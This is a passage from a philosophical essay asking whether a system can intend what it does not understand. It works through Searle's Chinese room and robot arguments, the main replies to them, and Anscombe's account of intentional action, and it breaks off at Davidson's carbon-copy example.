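# Intention without understanding: can a system intend what it does not understand?

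## Intentionality, intention and understanding

An intention is a state that commits an agent to bringing something about. A woman who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday has settled on going, which is more than liking the idea or expecting to end up there. People usually understand what they intend. The woman knows what a zoo is, and she knows what she is doing when she buys the ticket. Whether she needs that understanding to intend the visit is a question about human action. It became a question about computers too in 1980, when the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published the thought experiment now called the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, and that a robot with such a computer for a brain would neither understand anything nor intend its own movements.

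The vocabulary of this debate is confusing because "intentionality" and "intention" look like two forms of one word but mean different things, and "understanding" covers several abilities that a person can have separately.

### Aboutness and aiming

Intentionality is aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that someone can have a belief about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A state's content is what it is about, or what it represents. The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it by picturing the mind as a bow whose arrows can fly at different targets.

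Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology From an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon contains something as its object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, we love or desire something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three theses here. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that these things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Scholars still disagree about whether this means that they exist inside the mind, that they need not exist at all, or both. The third is that intentionality is the mark of the mental, so that all mental states have it and nothing else does. Searle accepts much of this but denies that all mental states have intentionality. He includes beliefs, desires and intentions, but excludes anxiety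 and depression that are not about anything in particular.

Aboutness differs from ordinary relations because a thought can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Intentions depend on this feature of aboutness. The woman's intention to visit the zoo on Thursday is about a visit that has not happened yet and may never happen.

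A man at a window may believe that it is raining, wish that the rain would stop, and plan to carry an umbrella. All three states have intentionality. His belief is about the weather as it is, his wish is about the weather as he would like it, and his plan is about himself and an umbrella. Only the plan is an intention. The wish does not commit him to do anything, and it could hardly do so, since he does not think he can stop the rain. Every intention has intentionality, because it is an intention to do something, but many states that have intentionality are not intentions.

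The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion because philosophers use it both for mental states that are about something and for actions done on purpose. When Searle writes that a robot has no "intentional states", he means that it has no beliefs, desires, intentions or other states that are about anything. This is a broader claim than saying that the robot does things by accident.

### Direction of fit

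A belief and an intention can both be about carrying an umbrella, so something other than content must distinguish them. Searle's theory divides such a state into a content and a psychological mode, which is the way the person holds the content, for example as something believed or something intended. Modes differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the contemporary philosophy of action.

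Searle retells the shopping-list example in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A man goes to the supermarket with a list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and at the exit the two men hold identical lists. The shopper had to make his purchases match his list, while the detective had to make his list match the purchases. Suppose the man actually took pork chops instead of bacon. When the detective notices his mistake at home, he can correct his record by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper cannot correct his mistake by changing his list, because the mistake is in what he bought.

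A belief is like the detective's list. If it does not match the world, it is mistaken and the believer should change it. An intention is like the shopper's list, because a mismatch means that the agent should change the world, or at least that he has not done what he set out to do.

Both lists also have conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be true for them to come out right. For both, the man must leave with beans, butter, bacon and bread. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on Searle's theory, applies the idea to mental states: a belief is satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an intention if it is carried out.

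Two features of the example are relevant to machines. First, the shopper who comes home with pork chops still intended to buy bacon, so failing to do something does not show that the intention was missing. Second, one list is an instruction and the other a record because of how two people use them, and a stranger who found both could not tell from the writing which was which. Similarly, the symbols inside a computer do not by themselves determine whether they are a plan, a report or neither.

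### Kinds of understanding

Linguistic understanding is knowing what words or symbols mean. Practical understanding is knowing what one is doing and what it will cause. Moral understanding is knowing whether what one is doing is right or wrong. Adults usually have all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but it is also easy to find people who have one and lack another.

In 1948, before Searle's paper, the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a program in plain language that a person carries out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the instructions are for chess. He reads a rule, follows it, and writes down a string such as "N–QB7", which means nothing to him. He has linguistic understanding of every instruction but no practical understanding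 of the game his moves make up. People's intuitions differ on whether he is playing chess or whether the player is some larger system of man, manual and paper.

A person can also be partly ignorant of what they are doing. Oedipus struck a man on the road without knowing that the man was his father. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Anscombe held that someone in his position performs one action, which is intentional under the description "striking a man" and unintentional under the description "striking my father". Oedipus had practical understanding of his blow under the first description but not the second, although he understood the words in both.

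A person can also understand what she is doing without understanding the words involved. A traveller who cannot read the menu may know perfectly well that she is ordering lunch by pointing at it. Moral understanding can be missing even when the other two kinds are present. Suppose a bailiff reads an eviction order correctly and knows that the family will be on the street by evening, but it has never occurred to him that anyone could object. He may not see at all that the eviction is wrong.

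So the claim that a system "does not understand" is incomplete unless we say which kind of understanding it lacks. The Chinese room is about linguistic understanding, but an intention seems to require practical understanding, if it requires any. An argument that a system lacks practical understanding because it lacks linguistic understanding needs a premise connecting the two.

### The Chinese room

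Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will answer that he did not, even though the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs gave the same answer by using a stored "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle objected to strong AI, the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand it. He accepted the use of computers to study the mind, a position he called weak AI.

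To test that view, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first, then a third batch with more English rules on which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

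For comparison, Searle imagines that the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To an outside reader, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. But while he knows what the English stories are about, he has no idea that the Chinese text mentions a restaurant or a hamburger, or that it is a story at all.

Searle argues that the man has everything a computer gets from its program and still understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. In his phrase, the computer has "a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols by their form but no grasp of what they mean. He describes the computer's understanding as zero, not merely incomplete. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards human brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial machine with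 the same causal powers as a brain might think too. But he denies that a machine could think solely because it runs the right program.

The most obvious objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still nothing in him would understand Chinese. This assumes that a system wholly inside a man cannot understand anything he does not. David Cole attacked the assumption in 1984 with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose that each neuron in Cole's head were conscious. None of them would understand English, and they might find it absurd that together they produced someone who did, yet Cole understands English. His case shows that asking the man whether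 he understands Chinese is a weaker test than it looks, since the understanding might belong to something other than the man, though it does not prove that the room understands Chinese.

### Having a state and getting it right

Searle agreed with critics that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He understands English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. His argument requires only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence.

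A footnote to that passage matters more for the question of intention. Searle notes there that "understanding" implies both that someone has certain mental states and that those states are true, valid or successful. His argument concerns only whether someone has the states. A careless reader of the hamburger story might come away believing that the man ate his meal. She has misunderstood the story, but she does have a belief about a man and a hamburger, though a false one. The man in the room gives only correct answers, but they don't express beliefs about the hamburger, because he has none.

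Oedipus belongs with the careless reader in this classification. He had many beliefs about the man on the road, but he lacked the true belief that the man was his father. This differs from the lack Searle attributes to computers, although we could naturally say "he did not understand what he was doing" in both cases. Examples of people who act in ignorance or confusion therefore cannot simply stand in for the case of a machine that, if Searle is right, has no states with content at all.

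Searle is well aware that people speak of machines as if they had such states. They say that an automatic door "knows" when to open and that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. He thinks that these ways of talking come naturally because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that they prove nothing. Three terms from the wider debate help to keep the cases apart:

- Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has in its own right, through no one's interpretation, as Searle takes a person's belief about rain to have.
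- Derived intentionality is aboutness that users or interpreters lend to a thing, as the shopper and the detective do to the ink on their lists.
- As-if intentionality is Searle's term for talk of a thing as though it had mental states when it has none, like the talk about the door.

Searle writes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. Other philosophers dispute whether anything has original intentionality in the sense that this contrast between people and computers requires.

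### Two questions

The question of aboutness without understanding is whether a state can be about something its owner does not comprehend. One of the Chinese characters is about hamburgers to the people outside the room, but not to the man who copies it. This leaves open whether some state of his own, or of a machine in his place, could be about hamburgers while its owner had no idea what a hamburger was.

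If a system cannot have mental states about something it does not understand, then it cannot intend that thing, since every intention is about what it aims at. But being able to have such states would not settle whether the system can intend the thing. An intention also commits the system to bringing its aim about, and that commitment may require a kind of understanding that merely having a mental state about the aim does not.

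## How Searle moves from no understanding to no intention

In the original Chinese room, the only action is a man handing out pieces of paper. The question of intention comes up when Searle gives the program a body.

### A man inside a robot

Searle presented the Chinese room argument to several AI researchers before he published it, and his paper answers their replies. The robot reply came from Yale. Its supporters proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program would make the robot do something very like walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

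Searle first points out that this reply gives up the thesis he is attacking, that thinking is solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols, because it requires the computer to have causal contact with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. He receives Chinese symbols and English rules as before, but he does not know that some of the symbols now come from the camera and that some of those he hands back drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, a little man in its head, but one who does not know what is going on. He concludes that "the robot has no intentional states at all" and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

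The combination reply, from Berkeley and Stanford, adds a computer in the robot's skull that simulates all the synapses of a human brain. The robot behaves exactly like a person, and we are to think of the whole thing as one system. Searle concedes that it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit this robot with mental states if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would do so only because of how it looked and behaved. If we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The man cannot see through the robot's camera, he understands nothing of its conversations with people, and "he doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". Searle adds that the system made up of man and robot doesn't see, understand or intend these things either, "for the reasons stated earlier", and most of the dispute about machine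 intention concerns this claim about the system.

Searle makes an exception for the man's own intentionality in manipulating the symbols. When the man copies out a squiggle, he means to copy it. He is otherwise an ordinary agent who doesn't know about the arm, so if the squiggle makes the arm swing, he has swung it unintentionally. His action is intentional under one description and unintentional under another, as when Oedipus intentionally struck a man without knowing that the man was his father.

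Searle predicts that we would stop supposing the robot had a mind if we could account for its behaviour without that supposition. This does not establish his conclusion that the robot has no intentions, because we could lose our reason to believe in an intention that exists. A complete account of a woman's nerve cells might explain why her arm went up without mentioning what she intended, and nobody would infer that she intended nothing. Searle can answer that her brain, unlike the program, has the causal powers that produce mental states, but then his argument depends on those powers and not on whether we have another explanation. The prediction is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests it on the case of a spouse of many years who turns out to be silicon inside, and mentions a television episode whose hero falls in love with a companion he knows from the start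 is an android.

### The argument in steps

Searle does not set out the argument about the arm formally. One way to reconstruct it is this:

1. The man inside the robot runs the robot's program.
2. The man does not intend to move the robot's arm.
3. If the man does not intend to move the arm, then neither does the system of man and robot.
4. So a system can run the program, and move an arm by running it, without intending to move the arm.
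5. A robot with an ordinary computer in place of the man has nothing further that would give it this intention.
6. So the robot with the computer does not intend to move its arm.

Step 4 follows from the first three and is an instance of the claim Searle officially defends, that no program is enough by itself for a mind. Step 6 is stronger and does not follow from step 4 without premise 5, which is in effect the claim that this robot lacks the right causal powers. Searle needs that premise because he allows that an artificial machine with those powers might have a mind. His statement that the robot has no intentional states at all also depends on premise 5.

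Premise 2 is hard to deny, and in this respect the argument about intention is stronger than the one about Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser objects that Searle is too quick to infer that he understands nothing from the fact that this seems obvious to him. Perhaps Searle understands Chinese without being aware of it. It would be much stranger to suppose that he unconsciously intends to raise an arm he does not suspect exists.

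### Two ways to connect understanding and intention

None of the six steps mentions understanding, although understanding is what the paper is mainly about. There are two ways to bring it in.

On the common-source reading, a formal program supplies no content, so a system can neither understand nor intend anything just by running one. A system needs states that are about hamburgers to understand a story about a hamburger, and it needs a state that is about the arm to intend to move an arm. A system whose symbols are not about anything can do neither, and its lack of understanding does not explain its lack of intention, or vice versa.

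On the dependence reading, intending a thing requires understanding it. Because the robot does not understand what an arm is or what it would be to move one, it does not intend to move its arm.

Different evidence would count against each reading. If a woman can intend something she does not comprehend, the dependence reading fails, because it relies on a general principle about intending. Her case does not count against the common-source reading, since she has plenty of states with content. If a machine has an internal state that really is about its arm, the common-source reading removes Searle's obstacle to its having intentions, even if the machine cannot follow a story. On the dependence reading, we would still have to ask whether it understood what it was doing.

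The 1980 paper mostly supports the common-source reading. Searle counts intentions, like beliefs, among the states that are about something. He writes that the camera and motors add "nothing by way of understanding, in particular, or intentionality in general", which treats the lack of understanding as one case of a wider lack. He lists the man's failures to see, to intend and to understand together, and offers none of them as the reason for another. He does connect understanding with intentional states in the footnote on what "understanding" implies, but there he says that understanding something requires having states that are about it, not the reverse. He also thinks it natural to credit dogs and apes with intentional states, which would be odd if he thought such states required language.

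Searle makes the point most clearly with arithmetic. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4", but Searle says it has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. His point is that the symbols have no interpretation as far as the computer is concerned, not that it lacks further information about how to interpret them. If a robot's command for raising its arm is like that "4", the robot is not aiming at anything, so we should not describe it as aiming at something it fails to comprehend.

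One passage, however, supports the dependence reading. Searle says that inside the robot he understands nothing except the rules for the symbols, and almost at once he denies that the robot has any intentional states, as though the second point followed from the first. The dependence reading also gives a natural explanation of why the man does not intend to move the arm, namely that he does not know about it. But his case can't decide between the readings, because he lacks any thought of the arm as well as any understanding of it. Suppose instead that someone had told him that a certain squiggle "works the lever" but had refused to tell him what the lever was. He could then hand out the squiggle intending to work the lever, and his case would test the principle that intending requires understanding.

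In 2011, after IBM's question-answering program Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Searle wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" The headline suggests the dependence reading, since one might wonder how a program could try to win without knowing what winning was, but it does not establish that reading. A runner who collapses over the finishing line can have meant to win without knowing that she came first. *Just FYI*, Warthen's blog post on the article, quotes the explanation that follows the headline. Searle goes through the Chinese room again and says that Watson understands nothing because it has no way to get from symbols to meanings. This is the common-source explanation of a failure to understand, and in the quoted passages he does not say whether Watson was trying to do anything.

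### From the man to the system

On either reading, Searle needs premise 3 to move from a claim about the man to one about the system. The "reasons stated earlier" are his answer to the systems reply, the objection that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle argues that once the man has memorised the rules, the system is "just a part of him" and cannot understand what he does not.

This answer does not transfer well to the robot. A man can memorise a rule book, but not a camera or a mechanical arm. They remain outside him, as do the causal links from a nail in front of the camera to the symbols he receives, and from the symbols he hands back to the blow of the hammer. According to the robot reply, these links make the difference. Searle does argue that they only bring in more symbols, but that is a separate argument, and the point about memorising does not strengthen it.

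Searle also has trouble taking the systems reply seriously, finding it implausible that, while a person does not understand Chinese, "the conjunction of that person and some bits of paper might". A letter to The New York Review of Books, responding to a review in which he had repeated his argument, charged that the remark about bits of paper showed he had misunderstood the reply. The charge is partly reasonable, because defenders of the reply are talking about a whole working process, with instructions, stored data and a record of intermediate results, which is more than a man sitting beside a stack of paper.

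Searle's complaint about evidence is better. He asks what reason we have to think that some subsystem of the man understands Chinese, apart from the fact that the right answers come out. If that were reason enough, he says, we might have to credit the stomach with understanding too, since at some level of description it processes information and runs any number of programs. We can also ask what reason we have to say that the robot intends to hammer in the nail, apart from the fact that it hammers it in. If we answer that the robot tries again when it misses, Searle can reply that a thermostat also responds when the room is too cold, yet he refuses to credit it with beliefs. But premise 3 claims that the intention is absent, and demanding better evidence of an intention does not prove that.

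The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Searle's inference is invalid as well as unsupported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accuses Searle of arguing from part to whole, because the man's ignorance of Chinese does not entail that the whole he belongs to is ignorant of it. Anatoly Mickevich's story *The Game* (1961), described in the same entry, shows how the fallacy would apply to intention. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. No student intended to translate anything, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody did, since the people who arranged the exercise presumably intended the translation. Mickevich's hero, like Searle, concludes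 that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

When the man memorises the rules, the relation reverses, because the system is now a part of him. Searle then argues from what the whole man lacks to what a part of him lacks. Copeland doesn't accept this inference either. He says that modules in our minds solve the tensor equations that allow us to catch cricket balls, yet most people who can catch a ball could not solve a tensor equation. Premise 3 may still be true of the robot. But neither inference is valid in general, so Searle would have to show that his holds for intention in particular.

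Margaret Boden's criticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests why the man's lack of intention might not show that the robot has none. She argues that people, not brains, see bean sprouts and understand English. Expecting the man in the robot's head to understand confuses the causal basis of intelligence with the one who has it. No one thinks that the part of a woman's brain that controls her hand intends to buy a ticket to the zoo. The man has a similar role in the robot, but unlike a part of a brain, he can be asked what he intends. He would sincerely answer that he intends nothing about any arm, and we may therefore take his answer as better evidence about the robot than it is.

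### Whose intention would it be?

According to the virtual mind reply, a running program may create an agent distinct from both the man and the whole physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such agents to characters in a video game. A single console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, but the console itself cannot have both sets of traits.

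David Cole, who developed the reply in the 1990s, noticed that Searle had said very little about the conversation in the room. Schank's programs answered questions about what other people did in restaurants. If someone outside asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer will not describe Searle's breakfast, and his memories, desires and personality will play no part in producing it. Cole adds that a single program might also answer questions in Korean, and that the Korean answers might express different memories and beliefs from the Chinese ones and deny any knowledge of Chinese. He concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man.

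The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same test to the robot. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might reply, "My old friend Shakey". If someone asks the man the same thing in English over the telephone, he might complain about "these same four walls". We could also ask each of them what he or it is doing. The robot might say that it is hammering in a nail, and the man that he is copying squiggles, so if there is an intention to hammer in the nail, it is not the man's.

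Cole's argument identifies who would have the intention if there were one, but the comparison with video games does not help to show that there is one. Players say that a character wants the treasure and is going to storm the castle for it, but few of them believe that the console has produced a real desire. Searle can treat the robot's answers in the same way, as sentences that have meaning only because people interpret them. The physicist Roger Penrose, who is sympathetic to Searle, imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, and finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the people's rule-following without affecting their awareness. A robot at least has a body, so an intention to move its arm would not be disembodied in quite that way. But the man's testimony is poor evidence on whether there is such an intention.

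### The robot that smashes Tokyo

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which a giant robot rampages and smashes much of Tokyo. Searle is inside it the whole time, following the rules in his notebooks, unaware of what the robot is doing. The entry argues that he is not guilty of the killing and the damage because he is not the agent.

Searle in the robot is surely innocent, but his innocence doesn't show that he is not the agent. A man who flicks a light switch that someone has secretly wired to a bomb is also innocent, but he did set off the bomb, though he had no idea he was doing it. Searle might be like him, destroying a city unintentionally by handing out symbols.

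A better reason for looking beyond the man is that the rampage may be organised. Suppose the robot heads for the tallest tower, goes round a river on the way, and strikes again when the first blow fails. Nothing the man believes or wants explains any of this. If we replaced him with a clerk who would have died to save Tokyo, the robot would still take the same route to the same tower, as long as the clerk followed the rules and suspected nothing.

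So although the man does not intend the destruction, someone else might. The programmers may have intended it and used him as one more component. The robot may have intended it, or a virtual agent that the program creates. Or perhaps nobody did, and the rampage is a kind of natural disaster, even though the robot avoids rivers. Searle can accept that the programmers intended it or that nobody did, since he holds that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Suppose the programmers designed the robot to clear snow, and an error in the rules makes it destroy towers. Searle would have to say that no one intended the destruction. He may be right, but we could not find out by examining the man, because the man's mind would be the same in all of these cases.

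It would also make no difference to the robot if the man found out what he was doing. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if Searle had started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon have realised what the symbols meant. Suppose the man in the robot works out which squiggle swings the arm, and keeps handing it out. He now intends to move the arm, but the program and the robot's movements have not changed. Searle could take this as confirmation that a program does not determine what the man who runs it intends. But it also makes the man's intentions weak evidence about the robot, since they can change completely while everything else about the robot stays the same.

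### The connection between the camera and the arm

Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, attacked a different part of the argument, premise 5. In his 1980 reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he conceded that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having the beliefs and desires of the creature whose brain it is, so he could accept step 4 of the reconstruction. But Fodor thought a robot's internal states might amount to beliefs and intentions if they had the right causal connections to the world, and that a man sitting in the robot's head is not the right connection. He accused Searle of inferring from the failure of this one arrangement that no causal connection would succeed.

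This objection matters especially for intention, because an intention is supposed to cause what it is about. In Searle's robot, the arm moves only as long as the man keeps following the rules. If he stopped because he was bored, the hammering would stop too, for a reason unrelated to nails. In a robot with a computer, no one has to decide to pass the command along. But a dependable connection is not enough for an intention, since a doorbell rings dependably when pressed and does not intend to ring. Fodor admitted that we do not know what the right connections are. He gives a reason to doubt premise 5 but does not show that it is false.

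Searle answers that a camera can only supply more symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a ticker tape that prints digits from a video camera the man knows nothing about. His rule book now covers the digits as well as the Chinese characters, and he notices only that he has more work. This is true, but it does not answer Fodor, who can agree that the man learns nothing from the tape. Fodor only needs it to be possible for the right causes to make a state in a robot be about a nail, whether or not anyone inside the robot knows it.

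By 1991 Fodor had changed his objection. He now argued that each symbol must cause the next step directly, with nobody in between, so the man does not run the program at all. This attacks premise 1. Searle called it perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument, since it implies that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out. Searle has the stronger argument here. During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs for human "computers" who carried them out by hand, and it would be strange to say that they never ran them. But Fodor's original objection survives, because he could accept that the man runs the program and still say that the man is a bad connection between the camera and the arm.

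A brain-replacement case raises problems for both Searle and Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, Otto, who has one failed neuron. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, controlled by radio from the Chinese room. When a light comes on, Searle works valves and switches, following his program, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals just as the old one did. Neither he nor Otto knows about the arrangement. Suppose Otto reaches for a cup and the signal passes through this neuron. Otto surely intends to pick up the cup, but Searle, who helps to move the arm, does not. So a person can intend a movement even when someone who is part of the mechanism behind it does not. Premise 3 denies this in the case of the robot. The case also shows, contrary to Fodor's suggestion, that a man in the causal chain does not always spoil it.

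Searle could reply that the rest of Otto's brain is still doing what brains do, but that reply gets weaker as the disease progresses and the surgeons replace more neurons. Otto keeps reaching for cups throughout. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a similar replacement with computer chips. He pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that the patient would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Applied to action, the view implies that Otto would at some stage stop intending to pick up the cup, though his hand would still close around it. No one has shown that this is impossible. But if it is what happens to Otto, Searle's grounds for saying so must come from his claim about the causal powers of brains, because the man in the room is equally ignorant however many neurons have been replaced.

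### A robot with a dog's desires

In 2010, Searle summed up his argument as having shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the original 1980 argument does not directly support this shift away from understanding. That is not quite fair to Searle on intentionality, because he had already written in 1980 that no purely formal model would ever be sufficient for it. But the remark identifies a real gap, since one could agree that the man in the thought experiment doesn't come to know what Chinese words mean by following rules, and still doubt the general principle Searle uses it to support. That principle is that formal symbols by themselves have no content of any kind, and Searle needs it, or something like it, to extend his argument to beliefs, desires and intentions.

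The encyclopedia entry suggests that someone with this doubt might believe a sophisticated robot might have consciousness, desires and beliefs at the level of a dog without understanding any natural language. If such a robot ran after a stick, Searle could respond by putting the man inside it and giving him symbols from its camera and nose, with rules for working its legs and jaws. The man would not know that there was a stick, let alone want it. To conclude that the robot did not want it either, Searle would again need premises 3 and 5, and his observation that the man learns no Chinese would not support either premise.

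If such a robot is possible, the simplest form of the dependence reading is false. On that form, intending requires linguistic understanding, but the robot would intend to fetch the stick without knowing what any word means. A defender of the reading could say that the robot must at least know what it is doing when it runs after the stick. This would be practical understanding, which a dog may well have and which the Chinese room does not test for.

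## What an agent must know about its own action

The dependence reading needs a general reason to think that nobody can intend something they don't understand. The best one comes from Anscombe, who held that people know what they are intentionally doing, and know it in a different way than an onlooker would.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask a man why he is sawing, he may say that he is making a table, or that he has no particular reason. Either way, he accepts the question. *Anscombe II*, Holton's lecture handout on the book, quotes her comparison with the question of how much money someone has in his pocket, which still applies when the answer is "None". But if the man says "I did not know I was doing that", he rejects the question, and he was not doing it intentionally.

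He may give that answer about some descriptions of his sawing and not others. Anscombe lists several: he is sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. If he knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, he saws a plank intentionally and one of Smith's planks unintentionally. *Actions* (2011), a blog post that quotes more of the passage, includes her warning that what he is unaware of need not be a separate part of what he is doing. The squeak is something extra that he might not notice while he saws, but "sawing one of Smith's planks" describes the same sawing he is attending to.

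### Knowledge without observation

Suppose the man hears the squeak and realises he is making it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe does not count the squeaking as intentional if he knows about it only because he noticed it. A bystander could have found out in the same way.

Anscombe says that we know our intentional actions without observation. She introduces the idea with the position of our limbs: a man usually knows that his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Holton doubts that the example succeeds, because many people think that we perceive the position of our limbs through a separate sense. But the example only introduces the idea, and Anscombe's claim about action is easier to accept, because I can say what I am doing without looking. A woman who signs a form in the dark knows that she is signing her name because that is what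 she set out to do, though she would need a light to find out whether the pen had run dry.

The pen creates a difficulty because if it has run dry, she is not signing anything. Anscombe raises the same problem with a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what his workers are doing because he gave the orders, but she asks how this can be knowledge if they don't carry them out. Her answer is hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that she contrasts mistakes of judgement with mistakes of performance. On this view, if the workers build the wrong thing, the mistake is in what they did, as it was when the shopper came home with pork chops.

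An argument for the dependence reading can start from her account:

1. Anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it.
2. Nobody can know that she is doing something without some idea of what it is.
3. So anyone who is doing something intentionally has some idea of what it is.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, since a man who has no idea what a plank is cannot know that he is sawing one. The understanding it requires is practical. He must be able to tell a plank from the bench it rests on and have some idea of what cutting through a plank would be, but he does not need the word "plank".

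Step 1 requires more than understanding a description of the action. The man with the saw may know Smith well and understand what it would be to saw one of Smith's planks. But he does not know that he is sawing one, so he is not doing so intentionally. The dependence reading requires only the understanding, so it could still be correct if step 1 were false, provided that something weaker could replace step 1.

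### Where the man's intention stops

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump. The pump refills a house's water tank, and because the water is poisonous, he poisons the people who live there. Millgram compares these descriptions of his action to nested Russian dolls. If the man is part of a plot, he can explain each step by giving the next as his intention. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household.

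We can question Searle in the robot in the same way. If we ask why he is moving his pen, he will say that he is copying a shape. If we ask why he is copying that shape, he will say that it comes next in the rule book and he has agreed to follow the rules. But if we ask why he is telling the people outside that the man in the story did not eat his hamburger, he will say that he did not know he was telling them anything. Similarly, if a different squiggle makes the robot raise its arm, he will say that he did not know he was raising it.

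He intends only to copy a shape and hand it over as the rules require, because he doesn't know what he is doing under any further description. You can't tell from the machinery that his intention stops there, since wires connect his squiggle to the arm as dependably as pipes connect the pump to the house. The poisoner's intention extends to the house because he knows the pipes lead there and wants the water to reach it.

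An agent can also intend a movement without understanding the mechanism that produces it. To move his pen, Searle has to contract certain muscles in his forearm, and he probably could not say which. He contracts them whenever he moves the pen, but he doesn't intend to contract those muscles in particular.

It also makes no difference that Searle cannot see the robot's arm. A builder who never visits the site can intend to put up a house, because he knows what his orders are for. Searle in effect gives orders to the motors in the robot's arm, but he doesn't know that they are orders.

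Even if the man in the robot's head learns that he is raising its arm, he may not intend to raise it. Suppose a screen shows him that the arm goes up whenever he hands out a certain squiggle. He now knows that he is raising the arm, but he may go on copying shapes simply because that is his job. Anscombe considers a man who knows he is pumping poisoned water but says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. His answer does not present the poisoning as one of his aims, though philosophers disagree about whether people intentionally do what they merely foresee.

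Anscombe also gives a way to tell what someone is aiming at. A man cannot say he is doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't bring about the second. If the poisoner learns that someone has closed the pipe to the house, he must either stop pumping or find another reason to pump. But Searle would go on copying squiggles even if he were told that someone had unplugged the robot's arm, because he isn't copying them in order to move it.

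These tests work better for people than for robots. If someone asked Searle's robot why its arm is up, it might reply in fluent Chinese that it is waving to a friend. But we can learn what an agent intends by asking Anscombe's question only if the agent means something by its answers, and on the common-source reading, the robot doesn't.

### Ten carbon copies

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked step 1. His example is a man who writes with several sheets of carbon paper under his page, pressing hard because he wants ten legible copies. The man doubts that he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom sheet. Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote Davidson as saying that if the man is producing ten legible copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally". They add that the case has persuaded a number of philosophers that intentional action does not require knowledge.

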